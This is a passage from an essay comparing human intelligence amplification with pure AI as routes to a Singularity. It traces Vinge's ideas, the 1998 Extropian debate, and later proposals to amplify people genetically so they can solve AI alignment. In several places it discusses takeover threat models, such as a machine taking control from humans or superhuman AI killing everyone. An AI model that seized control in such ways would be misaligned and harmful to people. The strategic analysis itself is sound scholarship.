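Vinge also saw something hopeful in weaker boundaries between selves. At the 1993 panel, Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would spend their lives "competing against each other". In the transcript NASA printed, Vinge replied that there are "many different styles of Darwinianism". Animals succeed by living long enough to raise young who can do the same. Bacteria can pass genes to one another directly, so they have more in common than rival animals do. Information and success spread among them by sharing, and their competition hardly resembles that between animals.

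Vinge returned to the idea in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, his essay for the 1996 British national science-fiction convention. He admitted that people who expect superhuman minds to treat us as we treat animals have much to fear, but he thought bacteria and business corporations were better guides to such minds. In the network he imagined, with billions of nodes, a very large mind might form to work on a complex problem, then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for tasks that required moving about or working over poor connections. He concluded that such a world "need not be a cruel world", although it would still frighten people because it undermines the idea of a persistent self.

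The essay answers the fear that amplified people would keep the violent instincts they inherited from evolution. A mind that does not draw a sharp line between itself and its rivals has less reason to fight them to the death. But the hope that amplified people would be gentle because they remember being ordinary requires the person who remembers to survive the change. Blurring the line between self and rival would reduce violence, but it would also weaken the person whose memories were supposed to restrain it.

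One of Vinge's examples is less reassuring than he made it sound. Almost two billion years ago, oxygen poisoned the atmosphere for bacteria that could not live with it and drove them from the Earth's open surface. Vinge counted them as part of the library of solutions that bacteria preserve, because they still survive in out-of-the-way places. Unaltered people could survive in the same way, in places the new minds had no use for. That would be much better than extinction, but far worse than the benign treatment he had hoped for in 1993.

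### Good and evil after the Singularity

Vinge said that a world of merging minds fits many of our happiest dreams, because in it "we can truly know one another", but that it is also very like his worst case. In that case, minds of roughly human quality would serve as parts of larger ones. Some would only process signals, while others would be very human-like but so single-minded that they would have been put in a mental hospital in 1993. He concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", which he thought assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only slow, weak connections between them.

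The answer seems too quick. Both views describe minds that have become parts of something larger. To tell which one a particular case resembles, we can ask whether the part agreed to join, whether it suffers, and whether it can leave. These questions from the classical frame are harder to answer if no lasting mind exists to give consent, but they still have meaning. People already apply the frame to minds that change a great deal, for example when they hold a man of 60 to a promise he made at 20.

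In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher Roden (2013) replied to this passage. He agreed that the worry would be justified in one case, if richly connected minds had experiences without any sense of being a person with a continuing life. Such minds could not think of their lives as going better or worse, whereas much of human ethics values the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life.

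However, Roden denied that we can conclude in advance that posthumans would be beyond evaluation. He treated humanity as a vast system of people, languages, institutions and machines, and defined posthumans as descendants of that system that can live outside it because of technical change. This definition leaves open how strange they would be. Because he rejected a fixed human essence, he also saw no fixed limit on what humans can understand. Some beings might think in both human and posthuman ways and could interpret between them. But he thought that nobody could judge posthumans before some existed, and concluded that people who want to judge them have an interest in making or becoming them.

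This is little help to someone choosing between amplification and pure AI, because they have to choose before the evidence is available. Roden considered the objection that caution should come first, and replied that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost every decision, including the decision to give a technology up. A milder rule would require some evidence of harm, but that evidence would appear only when the technology was nearly ready. He allowed that the separation might be gradual. If it were, people could learn from the early stages while they could still change course, which is another reason to prefer gradual amplification to abrupt amplification.

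"Safer" also keeps a clear meaning for unaltered people, whatever becomes of the others. They would still be separate minds that communicate slowly, much as the classical frame assumes, and they could still die, suffer or lose their freedom. Roden discussed Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for anyone with a personal consciousness to follow, and break up inhabited planets for more productive uses. He warned against assuming that a world with posthumans and no humans must be worse than one with humans and no posthumans. But people living on one of those planets could know that the new economy is unsafe without settling that question.

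It is much less clear what "safer" means for the people who are amplified. Someone who merges with a thousand others may have died, or may have become greater than she was, and no one can include her in a comparison of risks without first deciding which. Vinge thought the new era would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be", so choosing amplification would not remove this uncertainty.

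### Rules that might survive

Vinge believed that some notions of ethics would still apply. He saw "glimmerings" of them in I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule, on how to treat one's inferiors, and possibly in rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the Meta-Golden Rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it, and he asked readers for help. People on the Internet pointed him to related work by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", which concerned relations with extraterrestrials.

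People often benefit from following the ordinary golden rule because those they treat well can return the favour. An inferior may have nothing to offer, so any reward for following Good's rule has to come from a superior. Suppose an amplified mind loses 1 unit by being kind to unaltered people, and would lose 1,000 if a greater mind treated it harshly. Kindness is then in its interest if there is more than a one in a thousand chance that a greater mind will arrive and treat it according to how it treated them. A mind that knew it would never meet a superior would have no such motive. If the minds just below it knew this, they could not expect its kindness to depend on their own conduct, so they would lose the motive too, as would each level of minds below them. The rule therefore works best if no mind can be sure that it is the greatest there will ever be, which is plausible if minds keep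 growing.

Vinge hinted at a different reason to follow the rule. If people managed to live by it, he said, we might learn something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Humans who treated animals well without expecting a reward would be only one example of a stronger species being kind to a weaker one, but a relevant one, since amplified minds would grow out of human ones.

Vinge never spelled out the bandwidth rule. The simplest version would count minds as one self when they exchange information about as fast as the parts of a single mind do, and as separate when they do so at the speed of conversation. This would help decide who had made a promise. But it could also harm the human-like parts of a larger mind, because a part's complaint would count as the mind's own passing reluctance and not as somebody else's objection. A mind could also disown a partner just by slowing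 the connection.

Unaltered people would always count as others under the bandwidth rule, which doesn't cover how to treat others. Vinge's remark about benign treatment is in his list of extravagant hopes, and he did not mention unaltered people again when he described the ethics that might survive. In the annotated essay, he kept Good's Meta-Golden Rule in an earlier passage but dropped it from the one on surviving ethics, leaving only the bandwidth rule there. Only Good's rule would require a greater mind to be kind to someone who could do nothing for it.

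## How the Extropians answered, and the objection that machines would come first

The case for amplification depends on premise 6, that amplification arrives in time, because a kind amplified person can't protect anyone if a machine has already taken control from humans. Vinge came closest to supporting this premise in 1993, when he called amplification "a much easier road" than pure AI. In 1998 he debated his ideas with the Extropians. Several of them expected or wanted people to be amplified, but Eliezer Yudkowsky told their email list that enhancing people would take too long and that AI would come first.

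### The easier road

Vinge thought amplification would be easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind. This is a good reason only if most of the difficulty lies in reaching human intelligence, and going beyond it is a fairly short step. It also requires that engineers can use the brain's abilities without knowing how the brain produces them, and that the builders of a pure AI would have to solve evolution's problems again.

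The builders of an AI may not have to understand how the human mind works. Programmers did not need to explain how grandmasters think before writing chess engines that beat them all. If other problems resemble chess in this respect, a machine could become superhuman without that understanding.

Some amplifiers can certainly use the brain without anyone understanding it. The engineers who built the telephone network did not need to know how people understand speech. But modifying a brain without understanding it is harder. A company that has an old program but not its source code can give it better data and write other software around it, but will struggle to change how the program itself works. Most of the interfaces Vinge proposed are likewise built around the brain and leave its speed and working memory unchanged.

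The easy forms of amplification leave a person's main limits in place. Removing those limits takes the kind of knowledge that amplification was supposed to make unnecessary, as Vinge recognised in the case of the optic nerve, so it may be as hard as building AI. Brains are also much harder to experiment on than programs.

In *Sites*, a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1996) gave an evolutionary reason to expect trouble. His "Algernon's Law" is that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The idea is presumably that if a small change to the brain made people cleverer without any drawback, natural selection would probably have found it already. The name apparently comes from Daniel Keyes's story about an operation that makes a mouse, and then a man, briefly brilliant.

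The law is less discouraging than it sounds, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and the disadvantage might be one that people today could easily tolerate, such as needing more food. Changes such as adding a microchip were also never subject to selection, because no series of small mutations would produce them. But the law suggests that a single drug or gene will usually bring a small gain or a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky did not treat it as a reason to give up, since he advertised the page as a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with the technology of the time.

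### The debate of September 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson explained that conversations about the singularity tended to wander, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians' list. Hanson selected fifteen posts from the list, written by eight people, including Vinge (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

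Hanson had asked about Vinge's concept of a singularity, not which route to it was best, so it is hard to tell what commenters who didn't mention amplification thought of it. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, questioned whether AI would come to dominate every area that matters to people. Peter McCluskey mostly objected to the word "singularity". Neither mentioned amplifying people or gave any sign of opposing it. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were among the 21 invitees who sent no comment.

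Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, was the commentator most favourable to amplification. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from integrating humans and machines better, and that it could then spread quickly. But he did not claim that this would be safer, and he disputed the singularity, expecting "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

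Hanson used existing amplification as evidence against a runaway. He pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet computer hardware had not begun to improve any faster, because the design problems had become harder too. This counts against the expectation that each improvement in people will make the next one easier. It also counts against a machine runaway, since machines would use up the easy improvements first as well.

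Damien Sullivan, a list member, thought that superhuman intelligence already existed in the form of companies and markets. A company can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one. He expected direct connections between brains to be revolutionary for individuals but to make surprisingly little difference to what large organisations can do. He also doubted that they would make anyone wiser, since people contradict themselves and make silly slips even though the parts of a single brain are already very closely connected.

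Others raised amplification while discussing other questions. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, asked whether fast technical change would let one group leave everyone else behind. He thought amplification would speed up growth but could also speed up the spread of technology, so it was unclear whether the gap between groups would widen or narrow. Nick Bostrom thought the earliest superintelligences might be uploaded people if AI software proved very hard to write, but he guessed that AI would succeed fairly quickly once the hardware was good enough.

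David Brin wrote mostly about the long human history of hoping to transcend ordinary life. He asked whether people could design successors who would think of themselves as human. He disliked the idea of a single great mind that absorbs its members, and preferred one to which people would contribute while remaining individuals. He believed a singularity was very likely, partly because he found the alternative too awful. He argued that people needed to become wiser quickly because the means of mass destruction were spreading to smaller groups. This danger is a good reason to want wiser people, but it doesn't make their arrival more likely. Vinge replied that self-destruction was quite plausible, and would explain the absence of any sign of alien civilisations better than the singularity would.

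### Whether people could understand what came after

The programmer Hal Finney asked on the list whether posthumans would be understandable. People who said no often compared us with insects, which have no idea what humans are doing. Finney answered that insects can still predict the things about us that matter to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, and this instinct works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches thrive alongside people without understanding anything about human thought. He concluded that we might similarly be able to predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour.

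Unaltered people can take only a little comfort from the comparison. A butterfly's instincts help it escape a child with a net, but not a farmer ploughing up the meadow. People would also need to foresee harm done out of indifference.

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, thought that if amplification made people more intelligent as the singularity approached, they would also be able to imagine more of the future. The point at which forecasts fail would keep receding, so they would never reach it. People would always consider themselves human and think of the superhuman as still to come, though those who fell behind would find those ahead of them incomprehensible. Vinge made a similar argument seven years later about researchers who use amplification to keep up with events.

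Vinge granted that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon where others saw a singularity. He thought the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, although "augmented participants might take it in stride". He still preferred "singularity", because "horizon" implies that the same person arrives on the other side. He compared the change with the growth of an embryo into a child, which it seems odd to describe as merely gaining abilities.

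Vinge also told the list how likely he thought each outcome was, while calling it really foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from networks of tiny processors, a technology he would use in 2005 as an example of a soft takeoff. His second was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complex software. Amplification was third, tied with a gentle transition in which humanity and its machines gradually become one superorganism. He agreed that amplification "might be slow in developing", but thought it might then be explosive and could emerge unexpectedly from research that seemed unrelated.

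So five years after calling amplification the much easier road, Vinge did not think it the most likely one. The two opinions are compatible, because an approach can be easy to start and still take longer to finish, and because his 1993 comparison was with pure AI rather than a network of tiny processors.

Hanson had hoped to examine one precise claim, and ended up frustrated. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans. The reprint of the debate in *The Transhumanist Reader* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) credited eight of the thirteen commentators, but not Yudkowsky, who had the most to say about why AI would beat amplification.

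### The Extropians who wanted to be amplified

Outside the debate, Extropians discussed amplification mainly as something they might do to themselves. *Intelligence Amplification*, on Sandberg's large transhumanism website, the Transhuman Page, called raising human mental abilities one of the most promising transhumanist goals. The methods he listed ranged from uploading and bionic implants to drugs, memory tricks and better ways of managing information. In his talk *Amplifying Cognition*, Sandberg said that people would have to amplify their cognition to become truly posthuman. He then discussed what they could already do, which he thought was a surprising amount.

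Sandberg was realistic about the limits of existing methods. When list members asked about smart drugs, he gave a rule of thumb that users did 10 to 20 per cent better in most tests. For a qualitative improvement, he recommended better study techniques and ways of memorising. In a thread about "Practical Extropianism", somebody wrote that of course he wanted to be a cyborg, but asked what science could make him right now. The reply listed mental techniques first among the best tools so far.

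In January 1997 another member pointed out that people need a good deal of native intelligence to learn an amplification system. Sandberg agreed that most of these systems were "awfully hard to learn", but hoped that better design would make them simpler. If it did not, amplification would help the cleverest people most and widen the gap between them and everyone else.

None of this is a claim that amplification is the safer way to reach the Singularity. Sandberg came closest to discussing safety when he suggested that people should think about amplifying wisdom as well as intelligence. Designing a clever computer virus takes intelligence, he noted, but writing one is usually unwise because it will probably harm other people and perhaps its author. Amplifying intelligence alone would therefore make people better at designing harmful viruses.

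The 1998 debate therefore does not support Vinge's report in 2010 that many enthusiasts regarded amplification as "a safe and comforting path". Even More, who thought human-machine integration the likeliest route, did not recommend it on grounds of safety. Vinge named nobody and gave no dates, so he may have had later enthusiasts in mind, or private conversations. His related remark, that enthusiasts had concentrated on human-centred possibilities for twenty years, fits Sandberg and More well but Yudkowsky badly. Vinge himself doubted how long the human part of the partnership would last, and wrote in the same notes that, for this purpose, "biological life doesn't have legs".

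### The Slow Horizon

The speed objection came up in an exchange about Vinge's novels. Finney had noticed that the Singularity in *Marooned in Realtime* seems to come from a telepathy-like technology that joins people into a group mind, not from advanced AI. On 12 September 1998 Yudkowsky agreed that Vinge's early fiction was about enhanced people. He thought enhancement made for good stories because it is slow. He called it a "Slow Horizon", with a relatively long takeoff.

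He reasoned that enhancement works in two stages. People use their intelligence to develop a technology, which then has to make them more intelligent before they can develop the next one. An AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage, because it improves the same mind that does the designing. Yudkowsky joked that a novelist writing about such an AI has to invent something to hold it back, as Vinge did in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the laws of nature limit intelligence in some parts of the galaxy.

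Yudkowsky, who had written guides to enhancing intelligence by brain surgery, said the methods took years to work and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. If surgeons had started in 1998, the first enhanced researchers would have begun their careers around 2020, and any children they enhanced would have begun theirs in the 2040s. He conceded that a few enhanced specialists might write the last lines of the AI's code, "but we will not actually be the Singularity".

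The delay is much shorter for software and interfaces, which adults can start using at once and replace every year. Yudkowsky's stronger argument against these was about speed. He made it in his essay "Staring into the Singularity", first published in 1996. Chalmers (2016) traced the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985.

Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and machines as capable as people take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, after which their speed would in theory be infinite. Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because it left out improvements in the quality of the machines' thinking.

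The same calculation applies to a partnership in which people still do a tenth of the work at their ordinary speed. The second doubling now takes 1.1 years, and no later doubling can take less than 0.2 years, or about 73 days. After four years, when the speed of machines working alone has grown without limit, the partnership has completed three doublings and computes eight times as fast as at the start. After ten years it has completed 32 doublings, which multiply its speed by about four billion. This kind of Slow Horizon is slow compared with an AI, but people would find it terrifyingly fast.

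Hanson did not believe the premise. If progress in hardware depends on humanity's total thinking, it should have sped up as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without any such effect. If progress depends on the thinking that goes into designing hardware, doubling the number of designers should halve the time each improvement takes, and he doubted anyone would expect that. Sullivan objected that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that would produce exponential growth but not why it would produce an explosion.

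In his reply, Yudkowsky conceded that the passage was implausible as a literal scenario and said it was an illustration of positive feedback. His real claim was that past human progress stops being a guide once technology can improve the minds that create technology. That claim covered enhanced people and uploads as well as AI, so it does not by itself favour AI. His case for AI relied on his own ability, for which he offered no evidence that anyone else could check. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

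In another post in the same thread, evidently also his, Yudkowsky accepted that his description of a self-improving AI would be irrelevant if the Singularity came through changes to the brain. He also knew that speed was only part of the question, having defined smartness in December 1996 by what a mind finds obvious, can invent and can comprehend. An enhanced person might be smarter in this sense without thinking any faster, and might see something that a fast but only ordinarily smart machine would miss. How much that would help depends on how long the machine stayed only ordinarily smart.

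Even if AI came first, amplification would not necessarily be too late, because arriving first is decisive only if the first to arrive can quickly shut out the rest. In More's view, an early superintelligence would depend for years on slower people and companies, who could amplify themselves in the meantime. In Yudkowsky's view, they would have between an hour and a year to do so.

### Whether slower meant safer

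Vinge hoped for a slow transition because it would give people time to think. Yudkowsky disagreed about that too. In his comment for the 1998 debate, he wrote that the period between the first enhanced people and superintelligence could last a generation and tear societies apart. It would also risk a war fought with nanotechnology, meaning weapons that build and copy themselves from single molecules. He thought a quick Singularity through AI would avoid all this. He also warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity, so at that time he was not mainly looking for the safest route for people.

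Yudkowsky (1999) turned this view into a timetable in *The Plan to Singularity*. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology could destroy humanity. Amplifying people, by attaching tiny devices to individual brain cells, was a fallback in case nanotechnology came first and a cruder AI running on the new hardware also failed. He admitted that devices able to work safely inside a body would be much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air. Anyone who needed the fallback would therefore have to prepare designs years ahead, trust whoever controlled the technology, or "cut a lot of corners on safety". This fallback was very different from the gradual amplification that Vinge had in mind.

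The plan's one gentler proposal was that people might watch their own brain activity on a scanner and learn to notice when they were rationalizing. Yudkowsky considered this harmless and possible with existing technology. He hoped it might produce people whom power would not easily corrupt, although he thought a government was very unlikely to hand them control. The proposal is one of the few from the period that bear directly on Vinge's worry about inherited dispositions, because it aims to change how people use their intelligence.

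Yudkowsky doubted that it would matter whether a mature mind had started out as a human baby or as a young AI. But even supposing that minds of human origin would be nicer, he asked whether it would be right to wait for them. He judged each choice by how it shifts the probabilities of good and bad futures, and waiting adds risk when something else might go wrong first.

Whether amplification is the better choice can depend on the yearly risk of some other catastrophe, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an amplified person would turn out well 70 per cent of the time and an AI 60 per cent, but amplification takes ten years longer. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe during those ten years, so the overall chance of a good outcome through amplification is 57 per cent, slightly worse than with AI. If the risk is only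 1 per cent a year, the overall chance is 63 per cent, and amplification is the better choice.

The disagreement with Vinge therefore depends partly on how dangerous the waiting period is. Yudkowsky thought it extremely dangerous because of nanotechnology. He has so far been too pessimistic about that, since the self-copying weapons behind his 2010 deadline had still not appeared in 2026. Yudkowsky later changed his mind about amplifying people.

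### Where AI and human enhancement stand in 2026

By October 2026 the machines were clearly ahead. AI could beat everyone at chess, and in the 2024 experiment on diagnosis, AI working alone had outscored doctors who were using it. Nobody has publicly shown a drug, an implant or a genetic change that makes a healthy adult anything like superhumanly intelligent, and brain implants are still mainly experimental devices for people with serious illnesses or injuries. Bostrom and Sandberg had already written in *Cognitive Enhancement* in 2009 that computing had done far more than biology to improve how people process information. Yudkowsky was right that machines would come first, but he was wrong about the dates and largely wrong about the method. He expected AI to need a tremendous amount of brilliant original coding, and denied that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would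 do. Companies have since got much further by training neural networks on vast amounts of human writing, which looks more like the approach he rejected. Their success also undermines Vinge's argument that amplifying human intelligence would be the easier road, because a machine that learns from what people have written benefits from problems human minds have already solved, without being connected to a brain.

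The comparison is less one-sided if amplification includes ordinary tools, as Vinge intended. A person working with a capable AI then counts as amplified, and amplification has advanced along with AI because both use the same technology. But this kind of amplification cannot arrive before the AI it depends on. It can satisfy premise 6 only if there is a period when AI is good enough to make people much more capable but not yet good enough to manage without them. The experiments on human-AI teams suggest that for some tasks this period is already over.

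## Amplifying people first so that they can make AI safe

Vinge saw amplified people as one of the ways the Singularity might arrive. Several later writers gave them a different role, as the researchers who would work out how to make superhuman machines safe before anyone built one. In this plan, governments slow AI down while parents raise children far more intelligent than anyone alive today. Those children then solve a problem that we can't, called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what is good for people.

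The most detailed account comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT. He spent about ten years on alignment research, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT (2024) proposed creating many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 205. He estimated that one person in a trillion reaches that level naturally. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been such a person.

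He did not want to go further, because changing how people are made carries many risks. Someone like this would still think with a human brain at roughly human speed, so Vinge's worry about what a mind becomes after growing for thousands of years would hardly arise. The worry could return later if these people developed better amplification, which TsviBT's *FAQ* (2026) lists as a possibility when discussing whether AI will come too soon for the plan.

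The methods have also changed since Vinge, whose projects were mostly interfaces and networks. TsviBT expected little from better tools, because nobody understands the thinking they are meant to support, and he rejected language models as amplifiers with a one-word "no". He preferred to change the brain by choosing or editing the genes of future children.

### From AI first to people first

In his 2008 chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky still preferred to work directly on AI. He wrote that he would be "pleasantly surprised" if augmented people built a safe AI before anyone else got the chance. He compared enhancing a brain to inflating a bird, and building an AI to building a Boeing 747. If the 747 is easier, waiting for the bird could be fatal. But he was not confident in his preference, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found a way to augment people that was easier and safer than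 AI.

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued for the opposite order. *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (Dai, 2011) reasons that there must be a minimum intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence. Present humans seemed to him "at best just barely smart enough" to build a dangerous one, and he thought it would be surprising if a safe one required exactly the same intelligence. He suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with IQs of 180 or above, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. If the effort ended in disaster anyway, he thought human values were more likely to have some influence on what followed. This is close to Vinge's original hope. Dai offered it as an intuition and asked readers for theirs.

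By 2024 Yudkowsky had come to a similar view. According to a footnote in MIRI's strategy update (2024), he and his colleague Nate Soares believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability, but should pursue cognitive enhancement, for example by uploading, and then let smarter people solve the problem. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described growing pessimism about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hope for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. In 1999 Yudkowsky had opposed waiting because he feared nanotechnology would arrive first, but a delay in AI became a reason for hope once AI itself was the main danger.

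Yudkowsky and Soares were more cautious in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they called enhancement the most promising of several options for the period after an AI shutdown, but said it was very uncertain whether such a plan would work. They recommended investing in other options too.

Vinge's influence on this idea seems to have been indirect. Dai does not mention him, although "IA" and "Singularity" were Vinge's terms. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) gives "because Yudkowsky says so" as part of TsviBT's reason for thinking that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the danger from AI. Yudkowsky knew Vinge's ideas, but when he debated them in 1998, he argued against relying on amplification. He more likely changed his mind because of pessimism about alignment than because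 of anything Vinge wrote.

### What the plan assumes

The plan depends on five assumptions:

1. Making superhuman AI safe is too hard for people as they are, at least in the time available.
2. Amplification can produce people who are able to do it.
3. A slowdown in AI lasts until those people have finished.
4. They help safety more than they help the development of dangerous AI.
5. Whoever builds the first superhuman machine uses their solution.

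Vinge's argument against bans counts against the third, so the plan's supporters have to reject part of the reasoning that led him to look for a safer route.

The first assumption could fail even if alignment is extremely difficult. Highly intelligent people without amplification might solve it in a century if nobody were racing them, in which case a long enough pause would make amplification unnecessary. Or people might lack patience or philosophical judgment, which may not improve much with IQ.

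A reader of Dai's post objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a species barely clever enough to invent windmills might eventually build space shuttles. The reply was that only the next hundred years or so mattered, because uploading or amplification would probably arrive by then without any special effort.

The value of amplifying people first depends on whether it would make AI safety possible or only speed up the research. If safety is impossible below a certain level of intelligence, as Dai suspected, amplification is necessary. If amplified people would only work faster, they help only to the extent that they speed up safety research more than AI development, since speeding up both by the same factor from the same date doesn't change which finishes first.

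Suppose that at the present pace safety needs 60 years of work and dangerous AI needs 20. Governments then slow AI research to half speed, and amplified researchers start work after 25 years. The figures are invented, but they show how the outcome depends on who gains more:

| What happens | Safety solved | Dangerous AI built |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown or amplification | Year 60 | Year 20 |
| Slowdown only | Year 60 | Year 40 |
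| Slowdown, then both fields go twice as fast | Year 42.5 | Year 32.5 |
| Slowdown, then safety goes five times as fast and AI twice | Year 32 | Year 32.5 |
| Slowdown, then safety goes five times as fast and AI gains nothing | Year 32 | Year 40 |

In the third case, amplification brings the disaster forward by seven and a half years. In the fourth, the safety work is finished six months before the dangerous machine, which is much too close to rely on. Without the slowdown, the amplified researchers would start work five years after somebody had built the dangerous machine.

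### How much genes could do

TsviBT based his hopes on scores that add up the small effects of many genetic variants. The best scores explained more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ between people. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or about 0.35, which he rounded down to a third. Raising a child's score by ten standard deviations should then raise the child's IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

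Fifty points would be an enormous gain, but it would take an average child only to 150. At the same rate, getting an average child to 205 would require raising the score by 21 standard deviations. Researchers also derived the scores from people within the normal range, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds so far outside it.

Choosing among the embryos from an ordinary fertility treatment would achieve much less. The best of ten embryos should score about 1.54 standard deviations above their average. But full siblings' scores vary only about 0.71 times as much as the whole population's, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.35 × 15, or a little under 6 IQ points. Even with 100 embryos, the gain would be only about 9 points. The actual gains would probably be smaller, because these scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

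Larger gains would require repeated selection in the laboratory. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, reshuffles a person's genes. If scientists could induce it in cells grown in a dish, they could pick the best resulting cells, combine them and repeat, without waiting for anybody to be born. TsviBT estimated that this could raise the score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000.

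But scientists cannot yet reliably turn such a cell into a healthy baby, because the cell also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to control which genes are active as an embryo develops. TsviBT considered getting these marks right the main bottleneck. It still requires a discovery, while the genetic half of his plan is supported by a good deal of data.

### The twenty-year wait

The children would also have to grow up, and TsviBT's *FAQ* estimates that it would take 15 to 20 years or more before they could help. One estimate in the discussion under TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 2* was that $200 million to $1 billion might make the technology feasible within five to ten years. Together, the two periods total 20 to 30 years, so a project started in 2026 would have its first researchers between about 2046 and 2056.

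Another participant guessed that it would take about 50 years. He expected a first, lightly modified generation to reach adulthood before anyone attempted larger changes. Funding is also far below the amount in the faster estimate. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026) describes a plan by the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give $2 million to $4 million to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment, a broader field than intelligence amplification.

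Many people who work on AI risk expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human mind can, in the 2030s. The *FAQ* concedes that genetic amplification is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but disputes that anyone should be confident that it will. TsviBT thinks current AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what human intelligence had already produced, and that they remain well behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. He also doubts that their help with programming speeds up the research that matters most. Confident forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong in both directions, so these arguments are a reason to be uncertain about when AGI will arrive rather than to expect a long wait.

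If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, the chance that nobody has built it after *N* years is (1 − *h*)ᴺ. At 5 per cent a year, the first amplified researchers would have a 36 per cent chance of arriving before AGI if they took 20 years, and 21 per cent if they took 30. At 10 per cent a year, those chances fall to 12 and 4 per cent.

Even these odds might justify the work. The *FAQ* considers a project that makes the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived in the decade between, which is about 5 percentage points at the lower yearly risk and 1 point at the higher. That is a large gain if it means avoiding human extinction, but the calculation assumes that AGI would otherwise kill everyone and that the project would succeed. If the project had a one in five chance of success, the gains would be about 1 point and 0.2 points.

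Amplifying adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but would probably achieve less. TsviBT put the optimistic ceiling for editing genes in adult brains at two or three standard deviations, because many of the genes have already had their effect. A contributor to *What Does LessWrong/EA Think of Human Intelligence Augmentation as of mid-2023?* (lukemarks, 2023) pointed out that doctors would have to alter billions of cells, whereas an embryo starts as one.

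Experiments on adults would also be slow. Researchers can learn about genes from billions of living people, but they would have to test a new brain treatment on a few volunteers and perhaps wait a year for results. The *FAQ* therefore expects adult methods to take decades without something like a Manhattan Project. A separate *FAQ* on weaker methods says that a key challenge is having good reason to believe a method raises general intelligence. People can get better at a test by practising, so a higher score does not prove that the treatment worked.

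### Whether safety would gain more than AI

Amplified people might not choose to work on safety. Another reader of Dai's post noted that motivating them to reduce the danger from AI "is itself an alignment problem". Many of the most intelligent people already build AI, and a child amplified to save the world could grow up to take a well-paid job at an AI company.

TsviBT gave several reasons to expect a net benefit, including the reversal test from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Few people believe that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best, so more intelligence would probably help. His later list of objections contains a good reply. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could do harm, and it would be no coincidence if the present level were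 the safest.

His better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build a powerful AI can fail repeatedly and learn from each attempt, while those trying to make the first superhuman AI safe may have only one chance and so have to understand the problem beforehand. If that is right, extra intelligence helps safety more than it helps AI research. More intelligent AI researchers might also recognise the danger sooner, and would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously cleverer than themselves.

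*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons to doubt the plan, though TsviBT doesn't endorse them all. One is that AI research might gain more from amplification than alignment would. AI researchers can test what works and combine each new technique with many existing ones. In alignment, the most important problems may not appear until someone builds a superhuman system. New ideas often show only that an approach will fail, and researchers have to understand most of the earlier failures before they can add anything. A thousand fairly clever newcomers could therefore speed up AI research a great deal while hardly speeding up alignment.

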